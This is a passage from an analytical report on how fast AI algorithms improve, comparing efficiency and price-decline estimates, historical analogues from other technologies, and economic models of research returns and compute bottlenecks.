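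The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found a wider spread in price per token, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the threshold. A later Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman counts the tokens needed to complete a task as well as their price, and estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

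Zhu's own index falls much more slowly. It estimates how list prices per token vary with capability across the whole market, then measures how that relationship shifts from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Half of the decline came in two months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and the price did not fall further in the first seven months of 2026. The first version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu has since withdrawn that result because the token counts all date from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall.

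Zhu also checked the capability scale behind the index. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if later models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them enough to reduce the estimated yearly price decline under one method from a factor of 2.4 to 1.5.

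The Rosetta estimate has the same vulnerability. The team measured Δb on the most capable models and k on Llama models, many of them well below the frontier. If contaminated benchmarks stretch only the upper part of the scale, Δb is too high relative to k, and the yearly factor is too large. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change the factor, because Δb and k would grow in proportion.

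Even a perfect price index would measure algorithmic progress only indirectly. Companies can keep savings as profit or sell below cost to win customers, and list prices omit private discounts. Algorithmic progress also affects running costs differently from training costs. Gundlach and colleagues note that the cost of running a model rises roughly in line with its number of parameters, which grows with the square root of training compute. If better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability 10-fold, and developers shrink the model and its training data equally, its running cost falls only 3.2-fold. Developers can also train a small model for longer, which raises training compute but makes the model cheaper to use.

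*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate of 3.2× half the weight in its average of four efficiency estimates, and treats its closeness to the pre-training rate as agreement between two kinds of measurement. Under the square-root rule, however, a 2.8-fold saving in training would reduce running costs only 1.7-fold. The rest of the fall in prices would have to come from other sources, such as post-training or cheaper ways of running models, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

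### Comparing the rates

In the table, "partly" means that capability scores include gains from post-training while most compute estimates leave out its cost.

| Source | Period | What falls, and at what fixed level | Includes post-training? | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | No | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012 | Training compute for a given image-recognition accuracy | No | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
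| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute for a given perplexity | No | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ablations and scaling | 2012–2023 | Training compute for a given loss at frontier scale | No | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Training compute for a given loss, with data and model size also fixed | No | 1.6× | over 5× if counted from 2024 |
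| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Training compute for given scores in small models | No | 1.6× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given capability | Partly | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 2023–2025 | Training compute within a capability band | Partly | 10× | 2× to 400× |
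| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given index score | Partly | 16× or 57× | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | Training compute for a given MMLU score | Partly | none given | 2× to 5× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's personal guess | early 2026 | All training compute for a given capability | Yes | 10× | 2× to 50× |
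| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 2024–2025 | Price of a given benchmark score, without hardware and competition | Yes | about 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
| Emberson and Roodman | since 2023 | Price of a given level of performance | Yes | 13× | none given here |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Price per token at a given capability | Yes | 1.7× | 1.1× to 2.4× |

Much of the gap between 2.8× and 10× comes from different definitions, since the lower figure covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Different definitions also explain part of the gap between the Rosetta team's 6× and Scher's 57×, because the team tracked the most capable models while Scher tracked the least compute needed to match them. The team's direct check is closer to Scher's method, and its median of 10× is compatible with his 16×, given how noisy both estimates are.

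The disagreement over pre-training is more substantial. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate and the controlled experiments cover roughly the same period, and both exclude post-training, yet the difference between 2.8× and 2.1× a year compounds to about a factor of four over five years. Researchers also disagree about how much capability extra compute adds without better methods. Estimates based on the Llama 3.1 models imply that it adds relatively little and that methods improve 20-fold a year, while those based on LLaMA 2 imply a 4-fold improvement. After five years those rates differ by a factor of about 3,000. Different definitions of algorithmic progress can't explain this gap, because the team measured the same quantity in both cases.

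How fast prices have fallen since 2025 is also in dispute. Zhu tracked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, which is closer to Epoch AI's approach, and still found that the price per token fell by only 1.6× and 2.3× a year. Counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use would probably make the measured decline slower. Either prices fell much faster in 2023 and 2024 than they have since, or one of the methods misses something important. Researchers would need to measure every month how many tokens each model uses to finish the same tasks to tell which explanation is right.

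## Evidence from other technologies and from expert judgement

Past rates of algorithmic progress do not show whether researchers will keep finding new methods until 2030, so foresight teams also compare AI with older technologies and ask experts what they expect.

### Algorithms in the rest of computer science

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one kind of problem, solving linear equations. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked how typical such cases are by tracing 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list.

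They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with problem size, n. For a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs a trillion, while one that takes n × log₂ n needs about 20 million. The typical family had only one or two such improvements after its first algorithm.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
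|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, sometimes because a new method made the number of steps grow polynomially instead of exponentially with problem size.

Some problems in the first group may already have a provably optimal solution, and others may have attracted little attention. Neither is true of training language models, so the size of that group shouldn't be read as a 50% chance that AI stalls. Of the families that improved at all, about four in five improved faster than hardware at a problem size of one billion, so a field that is already improving is better compared with a faster group. But these rates are averages over each family's whole history, and a family with a high average may have stopped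 improving long ago.

The table also shows that scale-dependent gains, like those seen with the transformer and the LSTM, were common long before deep learning. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, better algorithms bring a 15-fold gain with 100 items and about a 4-million-fold gain with 100 million.

Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors, which can make an algorithm slower in practice than its growth rate suggests. When they included these factors, which they could do for 65% of algorithm families, their results barely changed. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. To their knowledge, nobody has implemented the methods that are fastest in theory, because the constants are too large. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a theoretical breakthrough in matrix multiplication would not necessarily reduce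 the computation that training requires.

A more serious limitation is that Sherry and Thompson studied only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. Machine learning produces approximate answers, and nobody has proved how little compute a model needs to learn a given skill. Sherry and Thompson found that progress on exact algorithms slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then. They suggest that some algorithms had reached their optimum, that the easy discoveries had run out, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. If the last explanation is right, the slowdown is a poor precedent for AI, which is one of the fields that could have gained from the move.

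### Jumps and smooth trends

Exact algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps. For example, one family of algorithms arranges data in a search tree to minimize lookup time. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ steps. That same year, Hu and Tucker reduced it to n × log n, which was still the best exact result fifty years later. Averaging the improvement over those fifty years would suggest impressive yearly progress, even though all of it came in the first year.

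Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found smoother trends.

| Area | Improvement | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go programs | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear, as computing power grew 10,000-fold |
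| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Each competition used fixed hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) | Speed doubled each year | None, as old and new versions ran on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

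Overall, algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gain. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this estimate with low confidence. The 42% share that Ho and colleagues later found for language models falls in the same range, but the agreement may mean little because rating points and digits are not units of compute.

Grace warns that the fastest examples are partly a result of selection. People drew attention to mixed integer programming and physics simulations because they had improved so much. In a collection of logic problems that a researcher chose to illustrate progress, the time to solve one problem fell from about 1,800 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Competitions, whose organisers choose most problems without knowing how fast the next programs will be, show gains of 5–15% a year. A scenario writer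 who uses a famous success as an analogue repeats the president's advisers' mistake of generalising from an example selected for its fast progress.

The smooth and jumpy records are compatible. A chess program combines many methods, so small improvements to different parts can average out, whereas Sherry and Thompson followed one problem at a time. Suppose that improvements arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that each multiplies efficiency by the same factor. If a period brings n improvements on average, the typical deviation from the expected gain, in orders of magnitude, is

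relative deviation = 1/√n

The deviation is 10% with 100 small improvements, so a constant rate describes progress well. It rises to 71% with only two large ones, and a constant rate will then often be badly wrong over a few years. The controlled experiments did not settle which case AI is closer to. If the transformer and Chinchilla scaling provided most of the gains up to 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, then progress included two large jumps that don't show up in the statistical studies' steady trend.

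Even the game records contain jumps. Nearly all the progress in computer chess between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come at once in 2008, when the program Rybka 3 took the lead. DeepMind's AlphaGo later rose above the trend in Go. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, deep learning had already sped up progress in computer Go before AlphaGo, which accounts for a little of its lead over the older trend. AlphaGo's strength also varied with the hardware it ran on, so its lead was not due to better methods alone.

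It is unclear why algorithms improve at about the same rate as hardware. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* favours the explanation that researchers always have plenty of ideas but need faster computers to explore them. If so, a scenario with fewer new chips should also have slower algorithmic progress. The post proposes testing this explanation by checking whether parallel algorithms keep improving at their old pace, as parallel hardware did after the speed of single processors levelled off.

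### Airliners, antibiotics, chips and DNA

Hobbs and colleagues pair each of their four scenarios with a historical analogue. An analogue is useful only if whatever set its pace has a counterpart in AI research.

The analogy for the Progress Stalls scenario is the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, which made faster passenger flight impractical. Concorde later flew faster than sound, but few airlines would accept the cost.

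The nearest counterpart in AI is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Engineers could measure drag, but Ho and colleagues found their data too noisy to estimate this remaining loss. The analogy also covers only progress in the best models' capability. A limit on speed does not stop engineers from making aircraft cheaper to fly, and a limit on the best models' capability would not stop developers from reaching that capability with less compute. A writer who uses this analogy should therefore say whether catch-up progress stalls too.

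Antibiotics are the analogue for Progress Slows. Researchers discovered many new ones from the 1940s to the 1960s, until they had exhausted what their methods could easily find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have argued that ideas in general are getting harder to find. AI developers can also use up the gains from one approach, and the modest savings from most refinements to the transformer fit this pattern. But reasoning models brought a large gain by adding a different kind of training, so whether progress slows depends on whether researchers keep finding new approaches.

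Moore's law, the analogue for Progress Continues, is the weakest match for algorithmic progress. Computing power doubled about every two years for five decades because engineers kept making transistors smaller, with a clear target for each new generation. Algorithm researchers have no single quantity to keep shrinking. Growth in training compute resembles Moore's law more closely, because developers can plan a larger training run in a way that they cannot plan a discovery. Moore's law does show that steady exponential progress can last for decades when an industry keeps paying for it.

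DNA sequencing, the analogue for Progress Accelerates, became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new sequencing methods replaced old ones. A new kind of AI training could speed up AI progress in a similar way. In the OECD scenario, however, part of the acceleration comes from AI systems that help develop their successors. Sequencing machines did not design better sequencing machines, so the analogue supports the scenario's pattern of accelerating progress but not this part of its cause. Progress from switching methods also slows again unless another switch follows.

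AI has progressed unusually fast even compared with these examples. OpenAI lists doubling times of 10 months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy, or yearly factors of 2.3, 1.4 and 1.1. The eight-month estimate for language models is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2.8. This makes it harder to find a precedent for sustained progress at AI's measured rate, though the units differ too much for a strict ranking.

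Hobbs and colleagues chose one example for each outcome, so their examples show that all four patterns are possible but not how often each occurs. Estimating how often would require selecting technologies without regard to how they turned out. Sherry and Thompson did roughly this for algorithms by taking algorithm families from textbooks.

### AI winters

AI has had two well-known slumps, or "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s. Researchers had promised more than their systems could do, and disappointed funders cut their support. Hobbs and colleagues cite such winters as evidence that progress could stall and refer readers to their Annex C, but the annex does not discuss them.

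The chess record gives reason to doubt that a winter stops all algorithmic progress. Ratings rose fairly steadily from the 1960s until the late 2000s, through both AI winters. Hardware accounts for about half of that rise, so better programs must have supplied much of the rest. The 1970s were also a productive decade for exact algorithms. A scenario writer who invokes a winter therefore needs to explain how a fall in funding and reputation would halt the discovery of new methods.

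That link could be stronger today. Chess programmers could work alone on ordinary computers, while frontier AI research needs large amounts of compute that investors pay for. If investors lost confidence, AI developers would have less compute for both training runs and experiments. But Hobbs and colleagues report that most software developers already use AI tools daily, so AI developers would probably keep some income to fund research. A new winter would therefore be more likely to slow progress than to stop it completely.

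### How experts have judged progress

Grace's 2013 report also includes expert opinions that readers can now check. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Roger Moore, a speech specialist, thought the error rate for transcribing conversation was approaching a floor of 20–50%.

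In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team entered AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for the other entrants. Yann LeCun wrote that the result stunned the whole field. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems now beat human baselines on some tests of image recognition and language understanding. The general pattern Davis described did not last, though he had allowed for exceptions and mentioned Hinton's success.

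His mistake was easy to make, because the records available to him showed a real slowdown and no sign of when it would end. LeCun attributed the breakthrough to a well-established method, implemented extremely efficiently on graphics processors, combined with a large dataset and months of experiments. An expert looking only for new ideas could have missed it. The episode is a warning against treating a plateau in current methods as evidence that progress will stay slow, and it applies equally to experts who expect a plateau now.

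The nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios were more cautious and did not rule out a plateau. They expected faster progress in mathematics and programming, where good data are plentiful, than in robotics or open-ended work.

The interviewees' disagreements are more informative about algorithms than their forecasts are. Some thought more reinforcement learning and longer tasks could make AI more creative, while others thought current architectures set a basic limit. They also disagreed about whether models trained on correlations could learn how the physical world works or would need a new design. If current methods are enough, capability can keep growing through larger training runs and gradual refinement. Otherwise, the scenario depends on an invention, and none of the interviewees estimated how often such inventions occur.

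Larger surveys reduce the influence of any one person but do not remove shared errors. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, has said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. Correcting for that would mean assuming faster growth in capability, but it would not show whether the experts had underestimated the effect of better algorithms or of larger training runs. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how much past progress depended on algorithms. That question separates algorithms from other causes, but even a precise answer would describe the past decade and would not establish how much algorithms will contribute in the next one.

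It would be more useful to ask how much training compute, including post-training, developers will need to match a named model by a given date. The commenter on Scher's post made a forecast in almost this form. Even people who have worked closely with the data remain very uncertain. Over five years, the low end of Ho's range for all training compounds to 32-fold and the high end to about 300 million-fold. A scenario writer can use such a range to test whether a scenario is still plausible under slow and fast progress, but choosing a rate within it requires an explanation of what produces new algorithms.

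## Theory: how research effort and compute produce better algorithms

AI laboratories have multiplied their research effort while improving their algorithms. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures Karthik Tadepalli cites in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If progress stayed steady only because the effort kept growing, it will slow when hiring and spending level off. A scenario writer who extends a past rate, such as required compute halving every eight months, therefore also assumes that research effort will keep growing as before.

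### The idea-production equation

Economists who study growth link research to progress with a rule that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to algorithms, it reads

efficiency growth = k × (research input)^λ × (efficiency)^(−β)

Efficiency growth is the proportional rate at which efficiency rises, research input is a measure such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant.

The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

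Suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_I. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate g_A only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. The research term grows at the rate λ × g_I and the efficiency term shrinks at the rate β × g_A, so the two must cancel:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β) × g_I

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When growth is steady, cumulative and yearly research grow at the same rate, so λ/β matches the earlier definition of r as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

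For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2/3, then r is 1.5. If research input doubles every year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

Now suppose that research input stops growing. Solving the equation with constant input gives

efficiency after t years = (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

where efficiency starts at 1 and g₀ is the growth rate at the start, here ln 2.8, or about 1.04 a year.

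| | Research input doubles every year | Research input stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain in the first year | 2.8× | 2.2× |
| Efficiency gain in the fifth year | 2.8× | 1.3× |
| Total after five years | about 180× | about 9× |

Progress slows without ever stopping, although nobody has fired a researcher or reached a technical limit.

How sharply progress slows depends on λ and β separately. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1/3, r is still 1.5 and the history of steady growth looks identical, but five years of constant input would bring a 20-fold gain instead of a 9-fold one. Scenario writers can infer only the ratio λ/β from a steady historical record, so they cannot use it to determine which of these slowdowns to expect.

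Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that an r of 1 separates slowing from accelerating progress when AI systems do the research. With human researchers, progress can be steady even at an r of 0.3 if the workforce grows fast enough.

### Estimating the returns to research

The best-known estimate of r covers the whole US economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) compared research input with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the data. Between 1948 and 2014, research input grew 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold in total, while productivity grew 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing productivity growth by research input growth gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gave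 about 0.32.

These data are weaker than they look. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of highly educated men. The resulting series is so closely correlated with productivity (0.974) that Erdil and colleagues calculate that about 67 years of data provide only as much information about λ and β individually as three independent observations would. They could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean research input had no effect on productivity. Ideas may well be getting harder to find, but anyone who uses the figure of 0.32 needs other grounds for believing that this is the right measure of research input.

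Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four kinds of software. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
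| Boolean satisfiability | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

They had one average growth rate for each field, so they started from a broad range of possible values for r, about 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it. They warn that the intervals understate the uncertainty, because a single observation cannot show whether the equation fits the field.

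The highest estimate is the least reliable. The two-year doubling time for Boolean satisfiability is inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a claim in one paper's abstract that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware. Grace found gains of only 5–15% a year in competitions between programs that solve these problems. Dividing those growth rates by the growth rate from the same data on research input would give an r between about 0.6 and 1.7.

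Erdil and colleagues had much better data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Volunteers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and the researchers used the number of tests per day as their measure of research input. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, nearly three times as much, so estimates for other fields that rely on that division may be unreliable. The input measure is unusual because tests use computation as well as human effort. Developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would make testing look more productive than it was.

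Estimates for language models are higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts r at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson) gives a range of 1 to 4 for software.

The value of r matters a great deal for a scenario with a constant rate of progress. To keep efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, research input must grow 1.7-fold a year if r is 1.89, and 3.5-fold if it is 0.83. Over five years, research input would grow about 16-fold in the first case and about 500-fold in the second. Laboratories might achieve the smaller increase by hiring, but they could achieve the larger one only if AI systems did most of the research or if compute counts as part of the input.

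### Four estimates in one average

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, calculated r from recent data in October 2026. He wanted to know how efficiently AI systems could do research, so the cost of running a model mattered more than the cost of training it. He had few measurements of running costs, so he combined them with three estimates of training efficiency. The last column below shows each estimate divided by his figure for the growth of research staff, which is 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.4-fold.

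| Estimate | Yearly factor | Weight | r from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 2.7× | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5× | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Part of the gain in Gundlach's experiments that does not depend on scale | 1.09× | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is a 2.5-fold gain a year, which gives an r of 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The averaged estimates differ in what they measure. The second row includes the effects of the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, while the last row excludes them. The second row is more relevant to scenarios in which compute grows. If compute doesn't grow, the last row may be more relevant, and algorithmic progress could then be very slow.

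The choice of research input affects r as much. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4, while counting the compute used for experiments as an input would lower r to 0.8. The staff figures also begin in late 2022, whereas three of the four efficiency estimates begin in 2012.

### Why efficiency is not the same as capability

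The idea-production equation treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore separates two ways AI can contribute to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone lets AI systems finish their own tasks with less compute, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute is spread over more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough.

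To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's task horizon with data on how long research tasks take. He attributed 46% of the horizon's growth to better methods and the rest to larger training runs. He estimated the returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well above those for efficiency. Returns for both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the assumptions. He cautions that this percentage depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of runaway progress.

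His most useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. This makes measuring algorithmic progress more valuable than refining the rest of the model. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the tighter constraint.

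### Compute as a second input

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three uses of compute that could each hold back progress. Researchers need compute to test ideas, AI systems need it to do research, and developers need it to train the models that benefit from new methods. The idea-production equation can include the first use if its research input combines people and experimental compute.

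How to combine research effort and compute depends on whether they are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For instance, researchers with few chips might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. If every promising idea eventually needs a large test run, hiring more researchers only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

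Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research effort and compute can replace each other. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders.

Even complements can leave room for a large acceleration. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an example with an elasticity of about 0.83 shows that an unlimited supply of researchers with today's compute would speed up progress about 30-fold. The arithmetic is simple if people and compute have equal weight:

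research input = (½ × people^(−0.2) + ½ × compute^(−0.2))^(−5)

As the number of researchers grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the result approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting value. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 2 times the starting value, and with an elasticity of zero, adding researchers has no effect. A scenario writer who calls compute "a bottleneck" without giving an elasticity could mean any of these.

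Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are substitutes, laboratories should have responded by shifting strongly towards compute. In the simplest version,

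ln(compute/staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

The data gave an elasticity of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers appear to be good substitutes.

They then considered the possibility that progress depends on the number of experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the best models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though individual operations became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without also adding more large experiments.

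The data cannot show which of the two versions is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is the same every year, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

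The first estimate is also less robust than the paper suggests. It fell to 1.49 when calculated using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently. The paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This relieves a shortage of compute if small experiments are good enough, but not if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because the same algorithms make frontier models more advanced too. Ho reports in his essay for Epoch AI that OpenAI's Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale.

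Ho also warns that the usual models leave out the growth of training compute as a cause of measured efficiency gains. If scale-dependent innovations account for much of those gains, research effort contributed less to them and r is lower than it appears. But he thinks efficiency has recently grown about tenfold a year, and using this rate instead of threefold would roughly double the estimates of r. He is unsure which correction is larger.

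### How much compute past innovations needed

If large experiments are essential, the research behind successful methods should include them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this for 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for the published experiments in the paper that introduced it.

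Many of the 36 algorithmic advances needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a millionth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Nine of the advances used a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model, although they may need many chips.

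Barnett then asked which innovations would have fitted under a limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. I would put it less strongly, because losing half of all innovations is a considerable slowdown, and a simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. However, researchers facing a limit would probably have found ways to test some of the excluded ideas with less compute.

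Compute requirements have also been rising, by 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used more than negligible compute. If this continues, the typical such innovation will use about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Barnett expects that compute limits at this level could slow progress, even though developers used far more to train the largest models in 2025.

This trend has two possible explanations. New ideas may need larger tests, in which case a laboratory whose compute stopped growing could run only about a hundredth as many typical experiments after five years. Or researchers may have used more chips than they needed because the chips were available. Barnett's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only how much compute researchers used.

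They also leave out most of the compute used in research. Barnett counted only published experiments, which omits failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the methods at full scale. He also excluded post-training and everything that closed laboratories invented but did not publish. A first successful demonstration that used little compute is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory with few chips could have made the same progress from start to finish.

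### Dividing research among more workers

For additional researchers to speed up progress, they must also be able to work in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with the production of goods. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by repeating what it already does. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's result.

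Doubling research effort is valuable only if researchers can divide the work, coordinate it and fit the results together. Trammell calls this ability a missing parameter in models of technological development. Difficulty dividing the work could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

The exponent λ already allows for some duplication. In Erdil and colleagues' chess data it is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress only about 31% faster. But a constant λ still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.39, a million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress more than 200-fold. If some steps need the results of earlier ones, adding researchers will eventually make no difference, and the equation will overestimate what a very large workforce can do.

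Nobody has measured where that point lies. It would matter most in a scenario where AI systems suddenly enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold or more. The equation is more reliable if laboratories keep hiring people at a moderate pace, because past data already reflect most of the difficulty of dividing the work.

### Why more data of the same kind will not settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about these quantities rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Counts of papers in one field miss useful ideas from others, and counts of a laboratory's staff miss the academic research it draws on. The efficiency data are no more reliable. According to Ho, Whitfill has calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the figure Ho and colleagues published, because that figure ignores differences between laboratories. Dividing the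 growth rate behind the 2.8-fold estimate by nine would leave a gain of only about 12% a year.

Better records cannot separate the effects of research staff, experimental compute and training compute, because all three have grown together. No frontier laboratory has increased its researchers tenfold while keeping the same number of chips. Measuring the effect of one input would require varying it while holding the others fixed.

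Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, and Ho suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute. For example, a laboratory could give similar teams different compute budgets and compare their gains in algorithmic efficiency.

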